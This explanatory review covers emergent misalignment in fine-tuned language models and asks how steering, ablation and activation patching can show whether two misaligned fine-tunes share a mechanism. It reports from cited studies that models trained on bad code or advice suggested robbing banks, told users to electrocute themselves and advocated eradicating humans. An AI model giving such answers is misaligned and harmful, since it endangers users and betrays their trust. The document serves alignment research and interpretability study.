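# Causal intervention criteria for claiming that two AI models share a misalignment mechanism

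## Emergent misalignment and the tools for testing its causes

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears in a language model after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific set of examples, and developers usually expect it to change little beyond how the model does the task it covers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, however, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect car-maintenance advice and then asked it for quick ways to get money. The model's list began with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

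Suppose a laboratory makes two such models from the same released checkpoint, the starting model. It trains one copy on bad medical advice and the other on risky financial advice, such as putting an emergency fund into volatile assets or borrowing to speculate. Both financial examples come from the training data described in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026). Both copies then misbehave on prompts unrelated to medicine or money, and their activations, the numbers each network computes on the way to an answer, look much alike. Do the two models misbehave for the same reason?

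Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, one each on harmful medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. They then sampled eight answers to each of 168 prompts outside those domains. The medical, financial and sports copies gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. Researchers call misaligned fine-tunes like these, made deliberately for study, "model organisms".

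### From insecure code to bad advice

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security holes. The model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humans (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Of the models Betley and colleagues tried, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct showed the effect most strongly, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

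In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained on the same vulnerable code but framed it as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The model had learned to write nearly the same text in both cases, so the code alone could not explain the broad misalignment. The contrast may not hold for every model. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and got misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version.

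Training on bad advice produces emergent misalignment more effectively than training on bad code. Turner and colleagues released the medical, financial and extreme-sports datasets in 2025. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner's team got a 14-billion-parameter model to give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers stayed coherent. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with incorrect advice on health, law, education, careers, personal finance, cars, mathematics and science.

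Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the starting model's weights frozen. Next to a weight matrix $W$ it trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, and adds their product:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{r}}\,BA$$

The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the change can have, and $\alpha$ sets its size. The square root comes from the "rank-stabilised" variant; the original method divides by $r$. Haseeb and Tahir used $r = 32$ and $\alpha = 64$. Turner and colleagues still saw emergent misalignment with a rank-1 change to a single matrix. The method matters for any question about causes because two LoRA fine-tunes of the same starting model differ only in these small additions.

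### How a judge scores misalignment

To measure misalignment, researchers ask the fine-tuned model open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and have a second language model, the judge, score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and separately for coherence. Under the usual convention, an answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. The coherence threshold excludes garbled text, but a coherent answer need not be correct. The judge prompt in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) allows full coherence marks for a completely incorrect answer, provided it makes sense as something a mean person might say.

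The resulting rate also depends on the questions, the coherence threshold and the judge. Betley and colleagues found 20% misaligned answers on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that they had fixed in advance. Haseeb and Tahir require a coherence score of at least 70, while others accept 50. Nadaf's judge used only about ten distinct alignment scores, so a cut-off at 30 mostly measured how often it gave one particular score. Li and colleagues checked their judge against human scores for 200 answers and got a rank correlation of 0.60, which is respectable but allows considerable disagreement.

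Surface features of the training data can also mislead. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately. Most of this apparent recovery came from differences in response length. After the researchers equalized the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

To address such problems, Domingues and colleagues define emergent misalignment more tightly, as an increase in misaligned behaviour that results from fine-tuning, appears on prompts and in content outside the training domain, and is not explained by a loss of capability. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, on a scale from 0 (no change from the starting model) to 1 (the worst attainable rate). They then compared pairs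 of fine-tunes with identical misalignment rates on the eight standard questions. On the behaviour where each pair differed most, the median difference was 0.28, four times what resampling the test items would produce. Equal rates on the standard questions are therefore weak evidence that two fine-tunes behave alike, and weaker evidence that their misalignment has the same cause.

### Residual stream, attention heads and the misalignment direction

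Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token position. This vector is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write the update at layer $\ell$ like this, leaving out some rescaling:

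$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention step. In that step, several attention heads each carry information from some token positions to others and add a vector to the stream. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, then transforms each position separately. Because all these contributions are added together, a researcher can remove or replace one head's output. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers with 16 heads each, for a total of 576 heads.

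The misalignment direction is the average difference between a model's activations on misaligned and on aligned responses. Haseeb and Tahir took 50 prompts, each with one misaligned and one aligned response, and averaged the residual stream at layer $\ell$ over the tokens of each response. Writing $\bar h^{\,\mathrm{mis}}_{i,\ell}$ and $\bar h^{\,\mathrm{al}}_{i,\ell}$ for the two averages on prompt $i$, the direction is

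$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar h^{\,\mathrm{mis}}_{i,\ell} - \bar h^{\,\mathrm{al}}_{i,\ell}\right), \qquad N = 50.$$

To compare the directions of two models, researchers use cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The residual stream in Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120 dimensions, and two random vectors in a space that size typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.014, so even modest values stand out. Li and colleagues compared fine-tunes of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and found a mean cosine of 0.77 between the medical and financial directions. Readers might conclude from such a high value that one mechanism drives both models. The mean between the medical and insecure-code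 directions was −0.04, so the similarity does not extend to every misaligned fine-tune.

### Steering, ablation and activation patching

Steering adds a chosen vector $v$ to the model's activations $h$ while it runs, $\tilde h = h + c\,v$, where $c$ sets the strength. If adding the misalignment direction makes a well-behaved model misbehave, then that direction can influence the behaviour. Steering too strongly with any vector makes the output incoherent, so Wang and colleagues chose the strongest steering that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less.

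Ablation removes a direction or component from a model's computation. For a direction $\hat v$ of length 1, the researcher subtracts the part of the activation $h$ that lies along it, giving $\tilde h = h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$. For an attention head, researchers usually replace the output with zero, its average or another neutral value. If misbehaviour drops, the model was probably relying on the missing part. If misbehaviour doesn't change, the model may still have been using that part, because another pathway can do the same job, as Barez and colleagues point out. Any removal may damage the model, so the result needs a matched random control, in which the researcher applies the same operation to a randomly chosen direction or component matched in size, rank or layer.

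Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run with the corresponding value from another run, on a different input or in a different model. If $M$ is a numerical score of the behaviour and $f$ is the model, the effect of patching component $S$ on input $x$ is $M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]}))$, where $\tilde h_S$ is the imported value. Haseeb and Tahir ran the starting model and a misaligned fine-tune on the same prompt, copied one attention head's output from the fine-tune into the starting model, and measured how far the residual stream turned towards the misalignment direction. They repeated this for all 368 heads below a chosen layer.

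### Why similar activations do not settle the question

Comparing two directions involves no intervention at all. It is an observation, and several different causal histories would produce it.

A model can carry information that it barely uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. They applied it to Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into a limited number of features, to find which features the probe relied on and which ones the model's own answer was sensitive to. The two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features that ranked high for the probe alone flipped about 6% of the true-or-false answers, compared with 13% to 27% for features on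 both lists and 1% for random features. The probe's features therefore had some effect on the model's answers, but much less than their usefulness to the probe suggested.

Image models that count objects provide a starker example. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), probes accurately recovered the count from certain final-layer activations, but patching those activations no longer affected the model's answer. Patching certain middle-layer activations also flipped the answer, even though probes could read little from them. Two models might therefore share a cause even if their activations look different.

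Similar activations can also be an effect of the misbehaviour. A language model generates one token at a time, and each token becomes part of its input. Once an answer has turned harmful, the activations over the rest of it will reflect the harmful text, whatever caused the first harmful words, and the misalignment direction is an average over those tokens. Two models could produce the same threat through different mechanisms and have similar activations from then on. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that their direction may encode the content or style of the responses, and they use it only to trace which heads feed into it. The concern is stronger in their set-up because the medical fine-tune generated all the responses and all three models processed the same 50 pairs, so the shared text alone would produce some agreement.

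Two fine-tunes may also resemble each other because both inherited something from the starting model. Nadaf tested for this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. Nadaf ran the model on the same response twice, after a prompt that described the speaker as either dangerously reckless or careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations had to come from how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated domains, summarised each by a four-dimensional subspace, and found an average overlap between domains of 0.513, compared with 0.00078 for random subspaces. The starting model therefore already had a representation of a reckless speaker that any later fine-tune could use.

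The shared network also raises the baseline for comparison. When Nadaf fitted the model with random adapters of the same form, the agreement between the shifts they caused was 0.11 to 0.16, depending on a correction for movement common to all of them, while the chance level was 0.014. The medical, financial and sports fine-tunes agreed at 0.90, so the baseline is too low to explain their similarity. The inherited representation is harder to rule out as an explanation. It could be the common cause, if both fine-tunes misbehave by activating it, or it could be active in both while different changes cause the misbehavior. The cosine similarity is the same in either case, and only an intervention can distinguish them.

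### What depends on the answer

Researchers study these models largely in the hope that their findings will apply to other models. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that grew more active when as little as 5% of the training data was bad, while measured misalignment was still 0%. They propose monitoring such features as an early warning. We can expect this warning, or a repair that removes the direction responsible, to work on another misaligned model only if its misbehavior has the same internal cause. Otherwise the repair may do nothing or make the model worse. For example, when Li and colleagues took a direction from a model fine-tuned on insecure code and ablated it in one fine-tuned on medical data, misalignment increased.

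Explanations, like repairs, may not transfer from one model to another. Even a well-tested explanation of why the medical model became misaligned can't be relied on for the financial model until someone has shown that the same cause is at work there. If the causes differ, each new fine-tune needs its own investigation, and a defence that passes its tests on one model offers little assurance about another.

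## What "the same mechanism" can mean

Researchers who write that two misaligned fine-tunes share a mechanism may be making any of four claims:

- Shared direction: the same direction in the residual stream carries the misbehaviour in both models.
- Shared components: the same attention heads, MLPs or layers produce it.
- Shared algorithm: both models go through the same steps from prompt to harmful answer, whichever parts do the work.
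- Shared origin: the same process during training made both models misbehave.

Any one of these can hold without any other, so evidence for one does not automatically count towards the rest.

### How the four claims come apart

Two models can share a direction without sharing the component that writes it. The residual stream is a running sum, so an attention head in layer 10 of one model could add the same vector as an MLP in layer 12 of another, and every layer after 12 would receive the same input. Models can also share a component but not a direction. This happens if the same head is responsible in both models but fine-tuning has changed its output weights differently, so that it writes a different vector in each.

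A shared direction does not guarantee a shared algorithm either. Suppose one fine-tune adds the misalignment direction on every prompt, while another adds it only when the user asks for advice. The second model has an extra step, which a researcher who tested only requests for advice would miss. Two models can also run the same algorithm using different directions. If someone rotated the coordinates of a model's entire residual stream and adjusted the weights to compensate, the rotated copy would give the same answers by the same steps, apart from some details of rescaling, but its misalignment direction could be at right angles to the original.

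The same attention heads can take part in different algorithms. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Same but Different*, recorded how often each head of a small multilingual model, BLOOM-560M, became active on two unrelated English tasks, one about names and one about verb tense. The correlation between the tasks was 0.48, so they used some of the same heads. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. Two separately trained models could therefore run the same algorithm on differently numbered heads.

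Shared origin is independent of the other three claims:

- Direction: a researcher can build the misalignment direction into a model by hand, with no training at all. And the same harmful dataset will produce directions in Qwen and Olmo that have no common coordinates.
- Components: Trott compared nine copies of Pythia-14M, a tiny open model, that differed in their random starting weights but learned from the same data. Heads that attend to the preceding token tended to form in layer 3 or in layer 4, depending on the copy. Conversely, two fine-tunes with rank-1 adapters on the same matrix share that component by design, even if one learned from bad advice and the other from a reward for harmful answers.
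- Algorithm: bad advice and a reward for harm might both teach a model to pick the more dangerous option. Identical training, on the other hand, can end in different algorithms, and Trott cites work in which random seeds alone split models into two groups with different mechanisms.

### Formation and expression

Shared origin concerns how misalignment forms in training, while the other three claims concern how a trained model expresses it when answering a prompt. Philosophers of science make a similar distinction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) traces to Wesley Salmon. An etiological explanation of why a balloon expanded gives the history of the event, which is that someone heated the balloon. A constitutive explanation describes what went on inside, where the gas molecules moved faster and hit the wall harder.

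In medicine, a shared cause and a shared mechanism don't always occur together. *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms* (Onishi and Serpico, 2021) discusses two examples. People contract HIV in different ways but develop the same disease, whereas syphilis infection can lead to different underlying mechanisms in its late stage. Smoking can also cause lung cancer in one person and coronary heart disease in another. *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (de Canson) counts these as different diseases because the processes in the body differ, even though the historical cause is the same.

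Experiments on language models also divide this way. Betley and colleagues changed the training by presenting vulnerable code as material for a security course, so their result is evidence about formation. It doesn't show which heads or directions produce a harmful answer afterwards. Patching a head in a trained model provides evidence about expression, but not about how training led to the behavior. The reckless-speaker representation that Nadaf found in the starting model could help explain why misalignment forms so easily.

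A developer needs to know about formation to screen training data, and about expression to repair a finished model by removing a direction. Two models may need different repairs even if their misalignment formed in the same way.

### Interventions, parts and wholes

The experiments in this field rest on an account of causation by the philosopher James Woodward. On this account, X is causally relevant to Y if and only if one can change Y by intervening on X. An intervention is an outside process that changes X without affecting Y by any route that bypasses X. An intervention needs no human agent, whereas earlier theories of this kind gave free human action a central role, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*.

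The restriction on routes matters in steering experiments, for example. If a researcher adds a steering vector so large that the model's output becomes gibberish, the rate of misaligned answers falls because the scoring rule excludes incoherent answers. This drop comes from general damage to the model, so it is not evidence about whether the vector's direction carries misalignment.

Woodward's account deals with causes that are separate from their effects, but an attention head is part of the model whose behaviour it helps to produce. To deal with parts, the philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver proposed a test in 2007 that he called mutual manipulability. A component belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if it is part of the system, some intervention on the component changes the behaviour, and some intervention on the behaviour changes the component.

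*Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich) uses the example of a roundworm that backs up when its head is touched. Experimenters can silence a sensory neuron called ALML and see whether the worm still reverses when touched. They can also stimulate the neuron and see whether the worm reverses without a touch, or touch the head and record whether the neuron fires. The matching experiments in a language model are ablating an attention head, steering or patching its output, and recording that output while the model responds to a prompt that elicits misbehaviour.

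Baumgartner and Gebharter argued in 2016 that the last condition of Craver's test is incoherent. A behaviour consists of what the parts do, so nobody can intervene on the behaviour without directly changing some of the parts, and Woodward's definition of an intervention rules this out. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, also argues that the requirements on interventions make mutual manipulability impossible.

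Craver and colleagues answer that experimenters intervene on the input, by touching the worm's head, and never on "the reversing" as a whole. The experimenters then measure the neuron and the final movement. Each experiment tests an ordinary causal claim, and together the experiments show that the neuron lies on the causal path from input to output. This seems a good answer, and it applies easily to language models, where the input is the prompt.

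The repaired test also requires that the activity experimenters impose on a component be of the same kind, and in the same range, as the activity the input normally causes. For example, overstimulating the ALML neuron can kill it, but brushing the worm's head with a hair cannot, so an experiment with extreme stimulation would misrepresent how the neuron responds to touch. Steering can cause the same error if the added vector is much longer than anything the fine-tune produces by itself.

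Passing the test is sufficient for being part of the mechanism but not necessary, since a redundant part can fail it.

### One mechanism or two?

Mutual manipulability identifies the parts of a mechanism in one model. A researcher who applies it to two fine-tuned models gets two lists of parts and still needs a rule for deciding whether the lists describe the same mechanism.

Two models may do the same thing with different components. Philosophers call a kind of state or process multiply realizable if systems that are built differently can have it. Clocks keep time with pendulums or quartz crystals, and an octopus may feel pain with a nervous system very unlike ours. If algorithms are also multiply realizable, two fine-tuned models could use the same algorithm but run it on different attention heads.

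Lawrence Shapiro challenged multiple realization with a dilemma. Either the two realizers belong to different kinds and so share no higher-level kind, or they belong to the same kind and there is only one realization. Jaegwon Kim had argued in 1992 that realizers of different kinds lack the causal unity that a higher-level kind requires. *Functional kinds in the special sciences* (2020) defends multiple realization against both, arguing that things of different kinds can still realize the same higher-level kind.

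For misaligned models, the dispute is about which findings carry over from one model to another. If two fine-tunes run the same algorithm on different attention heads, a prompt change that disrupts one step of the algorithm might affect both, but deleting a particular head would disrupt the algorithm in only one.

Craver (2004), in *Dissociable realization and kind splitting*, questioned the assumption that scientists must split a kind whenever they find two realizers. Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, goes further and criticizes a popular theory that a natural kind, such as a disease, is a cluster of properties that an underlying mechanism holds together. On this theory, scientists can settle disputes about classification by looking for mechanisms. If schizophrenia turns out to have two mechanisms, for example, it is two disorders. Craver argues that finding mechanisms doesn't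 settle these disputes, because someone still has to decide when two mechanisms are of the same type, and that decision depends partly on human purposes.

One difficulty is deciding which of the many factors that influence a behaviour count as parts of its mechanism. Another is choosing the level of detail, because a fine-grained description will separate mechanisms that a schematic one treats as alike. Onishi and Serpico report Craver's view that any detectable difference has some effect, so scientists can't settle the level of detail just by ignoring differences that have none. On his view, our interests determine which effects are too small to matter. Language models are an extreme case, because any two fine-tunes differ in millions of weights.

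de Canson accepts that the level of detail is up to us but denies that this makes the sorting arbitrary. In one form of multiple sclerosis the body partly repairs the damaged insulation around its nerves, and in another it never does. Doctors count these as one disease or two depending on the practical question in front of them. But no level of detail yields a single mechanism that underlies multiple sclerosis and cardiovascular disease and nothing else.

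The reply does not refute Craver's argument, but it limits what follows from it. A researcher can choose to compare the medical and financial fine-tunes head by head, or only by the broad steps they go through. Once that choice is made, the results of ablation and patching do not depend on the researcher's preferences.

### Trott's axes of correspondence

Trott applies this question to circuits, the sets of components that perform a task in a language model. Neuroscientists face a similar problem because no two brains are identical, so they compare cells by gene expression, connections, timing and other properties. Trott proposes five axes for comparing circuits, which roughly correspond to the four claims.

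| Axis | Two circuits correspond if they | Closest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | do the same job | Shared algorithm |
| Relational | connect to other components in the same way | Shared algorithm |
| Positional | sit in the same layer or at the same relative depth | Shared components |
| Developmental | appear at a similar point in training | Shared origin |
| Configurational | occupy similar regions of weight or activation space | Shared direction |

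Two circuits can do the same job with different algorithms, just as two sorting programs can produce the same list by different steps. Circuits can also appear at the same point in training for different reasons.

Trott regards function as the minimal standard and probably the only strictly necessary one. Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* gives an example of a functional match, in which knocking out each circuit changes its model's behaviour in a similar way. Agreement on the other axes adds confidence that the circuits are alike.

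To try out the axes, Trott searched four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for heads that attend to the preceding token, using nine random seeds for each size and 16 checkpoints during training. Each head's score was the share of its attention that went to the preceding token, averaged over every token in a sentence except the first.

High-scoring heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens, in all four model sizes. The curves over training correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between sizes. Position was much less consistent, so the circuits corresponded on the developmental axis but only weakly on the positional one. Trott measured where the heads attend but did not intervene on them, so whether they also correspond in function remains open.

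When two models are fine-tuned from the same starting model, comparing their components by position is no longer arbitrary. Head 7 of layer 20 was the same head in both the medical and financial models before fine-tuning, and LoRA leaves the original weights in place. The shared starting point also makes a match less surprising.

### A hard case: English and Chinese

Zhang and colleagues compared two models that are much less closely related. GPT2-small was trained on English text and CPM-distilled was trained on Chinese text, but they have the same architecture and number of parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Anna gave a snack to", where the right answer is Tom. GPT2-small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.5% of the time, and CPM-distilled did so 84.5% of the time.

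Earlier research found that GPT2-small solves this task in three steps. Some heads detect the repeated name, others make later heads attend to it less, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name into the answer. Zhang and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that traces which heads affect the output, and found largely the same steps in CPM, mostly in differently numbered heads.

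Each model also has a type of head that the other lacks. GPT2-small has "negative name movers", which make the model less likely to output the names. CPM has "copy suppression" heads, which make the repeated name less likely. These take their information from the heads that detect the repetition, skipping the middle step.

The two models use the same circuit if the description covers only detecting the repeated name, suppressing it and copying the other, but not if it includes every type of head and its connections. Zhang and colleagues write of "largely similar algorithms", which is fair for the coarser description. A researcher who wanted to know what happens after deleting the negative name movers would need the finer one, because CPM doesn't have those heads.

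The answer can also change with the inputs, even within one model. Zhang and colleagues gave the multilingual Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct English and Chinese sentences that called for a past-tense verb. Verbs change form in the past tense in English but not in Chinese. Ablating the last few MLP layers cut accuracy in English from 97% to 47%, about chance for choosing between the past and present forms. In Chinese, the share of sentences for which the right verb was the model's top choice fell only from 25% to 24%. Ablating the heads that copy the verb, however, severely reduced performance in both languages. Whether English and Chinese appear to share a mechanism therefore depends on which of these components a researcher tests.

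### Stating the grain and the inputs

The claim that two models share a mechanism is incomplete unless it specifies a grain, meaning the level of detail at which the mechanisms must match, and the set of inputs on which they must do so. Any two misaligned models share a mechanism at the coarsest grain, since both turn prompts into harmful text, but no two fine-tunes share one at the finest grain, because their weights differ.

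A claim can be limited to certain inputs and still be informative. Woodward points out that a generalization with exceptions outside a domain can still explain what happens within it. For example, a researcher might claim that on open questions unrelated to medicine or money, the same 20 heads write the misalignment direction in both fine-tunes. Ablation and patching could prove that wrong. If the claim didn't specify the heads and the questions, the researcher could explain away any contrary result by switching to a coarser description or a different set of prompts, so no experiment could test it.

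## Matched steering and ablation as a criterion

A simple test for a shared misalignment direction is whether the direction from a donor model, A, has about the same effect in a target model, B, as B's own direction. Ablating A's direction in B must reduce B's misalignment about as much as ablating B's own direction does. Adding A's direction to the starting model must also induce misalignment, with about the same dose-response curve (misalignment rate plotted against steering strength) as adding B's direction.

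The ablation part comes down to a ratio. Write $m_B$ for B's misalignment rate and $m_B(v)$ for the rate after a researcher ablates direction $v$:

$$T_{A\to B} = \frac{m_B - m_B(v_A)}{m_B - m_B(v_B)}$$

A value of 1 means the donor's direction works as well as B's own, 0 means it does nothing, and a negative value means it makes B worse. Researchers must judge how close to 1 is close enough, and they should fix that margin before they run the test. They should also repeat the test with donor and target swapped, since the two ratios can differ.

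To test steering, the researcher adds $c\,\hat v_A$ and $c\,\hat v_B$ separately to the starting model and compares the misalignment rates at each strength $c$. The starting model suits this test because A and B both derive from it and it behaves well without steering, so any misalignment must come from the added vector.

### Necessity and sufficiency

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ablating a direction suggests that it is necessary for the behaviour on a particular distribution of inputs, and steering with it suggests that it is sufficient in a particular context. Neither result shows that the direction is necessary or sufficient in general.

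*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a direction that passed both tests for a failure it calls derailing. Adding the direction produced derailing. The researchers then projected it out at all 80 layers of the model, because later layers can restore a direction removed at only one. Derailed answers fell from 21 of 50 to 9 of 50 on one half of the test items, and from 23 of 50 to 5 of 50 on the other. Ablating a random direction left 19 and 23 derailed answers, respectively. The direction therefore accounts for most of the derailing, but not all of it.

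A direction can be sufficient to produce a behavior without being necessary for it. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a "language" direction to a small Qwen model that was writing English turned 99.4% of its characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. But when the model was already writing Chinese, removing the direction at an early or middle layer changed little. Only removing it at layer 24 had a large effect, cutting the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 18%. Later layers may have restored the direction, or the model may have carried the same information elsewhere. *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives the second possibility as a reason to prefer steering to ablation, because adding to one of several redundant features still shows what that feature does.

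Ablating a direction can also remove harmful answers when steering with it doesn't cause them. Suppose a direction helps the model write grammatical sentences. Ablating it would eliminate coherent harmful answers, along with all other coherent answers, but adding more of it to a well-behaved model would not make the model give harmful answers.

Neither test shows that a direction is the only route to the behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats uniqueness as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. It also points out that necessity concerns whether the output on a particular prompt would have been different without the component. Averages can hide this, because two directions could each halve B's misalignment rate while changing its answers to different prompts. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites work by Tan and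 colleagues in which a steering vector that worked on some inputs failed or had the opposite effect on others. Researchers should therefore compare the donor's direction with B's own prompt by prompt, as well as on average.

Misalignment may also depend on several directions at once. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) describes how both operations extend to that case. If the rows of a matrix $V$ are $k$ directions, steering adds a weighted sum of them, $h' = h + V^\top\alpha$, and ablation removes the component of $h$ in the space they span, $h' = (I-P)h$, where $P$ projects onto that space. The criterion stays the same as long as A and B contribute the same number of directions.

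### Two models with the same output stage

Two toy models can pass the whole test and still misbehave for different reasons. Each prompt has two binary features, $p$ and $t$, where $p = 1$ if the speaker is a villain and $t = 1$ if the topic invites harm. In the test set, $p$ always equals $t$, so villains discuss only topics that invite harm and other speakers never discuss them.

Both models represent both features and compute an internal variable $w$, which sets the logit, or log-odds, of a misaligned answer to $4w - 2$. A logit of 2 means the model gives a misaligned answer 88% of the time, and a logit of −2 means it does so 12% of the time. The models differ only in that model A sets $w = p$ and model B sets $w = t$.

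| Prompt | Intervention | Logit in A | Logit in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p = t = 1$ | none | 2 | 2 |
| $p = t = 1$ | ablate $w$ (set it to 0) | −2 | −2 |
| $p = t = 0$ | none | −2 | −2 |
| $p = t = 0$ | add 1 to $w$ | 2 | 2 |
| $p = t = 1$ | set $p$ to 0 | −2 | 2 |
| $p = t = 1$ | set $t$ to 0 | 2 | −2 |

Ablating $w$ takes the logit from 2 to −2 in both models, and adding 1 to $w$ takes the logit from −2 to 2 in both. Suppose the starting model has the same output stage but its $w$ stays at 0. Adding $c$ to $w$ then produces a logit of $4c - 2$, whichever model the direction came from, so the two dose-response curves are identical.

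The usual way of extracting a direction would not reveal the difference either. If we write the activations after this step as $(p, t, w)$, they are $(1,1,1)$ in both models on prompts that elicit misbehaviour and $(0,0,0)$ on the rest. Both misalignment directions are therefore $(1,1,1)$, and their cosine similarity is 1. Projecting that direction out of $(1,1,1)$ leaves zeros, and adding it to $(0,0,0)$ raises $w$ by 1, so the ratio $T$ is exactly 1 both ways.

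The last two rows of the table show that model A misbehaves because of the speaker and model B because of the topic. A system prompt that recast the speaker as harmless would therefore fix A but not B. Matched steering and ablation can show that two models share an output stage, but not what activates it in each model.

Researchers are debating similar rival causes for emergent misalignment. Li and colleagues measured how close each test prompt lay to the harmful training data in the starting model's activations. The fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation between distance and evil of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They argue that the models generalise from their training data and have not acquired an evil persona, since four models that were merely told to be evil showed an average correlation of only −0.08. But those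 four correlations ranged from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma, and Olmo's was as strong as after fine-tuning. The two causes are therefore harder to tell apart by this measure than the averages suggest.

Steering experiments on refusal show a shared output stage in real models. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, built three steering vectors for refusal, one by averaging activations and two by training. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, they traced the circuit of connections that carried its effect to the output. In Gemma 2 2B, about 10% of the connections recovered 85% of the effect. The circuits for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and a circuit found with one vector worked well for the others. Random circuits twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect.

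Cheng and colleagues traced only connections from the steering layer onwards, because steering leaves everything before that layer unchanged. Their method therefore cannot detect upstream differences, even when it finds shared mechanisms downstream. The steering half of the criterion has the same limitation.

### Controls for a matched effect

B's own direction is the benchmark because it shows how much a single direction can achieve in B. If ablating it removes only a third of B's misalignment, a donor's direction that also removes a third is a complete match. The insecure-code direction fails badly by this standard in Li and colleagues' medical fine-tune. It raised misaligned answers from 4.48% to 15.28%, while the model's own direction cut them to 1.30%, so $T$ is about −3.4. $T$ becomes unstable when B's own direction has very little effect, so Nadaf sensibly reports a ratio only when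 the confidence interval of its denominator excludes zero.

Matched random controls detect general damage to the model. They must match the candidate's length for steering but only its rank for ablation, because a projection ignores a vector's length. However, a candidate can easily have a larger effect than the random ablation control. In a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions, a random direction carries on average 1/5,120 of an activation's squared length, so ablating it changes the activation very little. A fairer control would ablate a direction that carries as much of the activation as the candidate does. Nadaf acknowledges not having run this control.

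*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes another safeguard, in which the researchers also ablated a direction that had failed their earlier checks. If this had also changed the model's behaviour, the method itself would have been causing the change. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, because answers to the same question are not independent.

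Without a coherence check, ablation that breaks the model will appear to remove the misalignment, since garbled answers don't count as misaligned. A dose-response curve will also turn downwards once steering becomes too strong. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, steered models in ordinary chat and as tool-using agents, and looked for the dose that gave half the full effect in each setting. In one OLMo model, the agent's response climbed to 0.995 at a dose of 30, then collapsed to about zero at 43, along with its coherence. A curve fitted through the collapse misleadingly put the agent's half-effect dose 20 units above the one for chat, while reading off where the responses crossed the halfway mark put it 3.6 units below.

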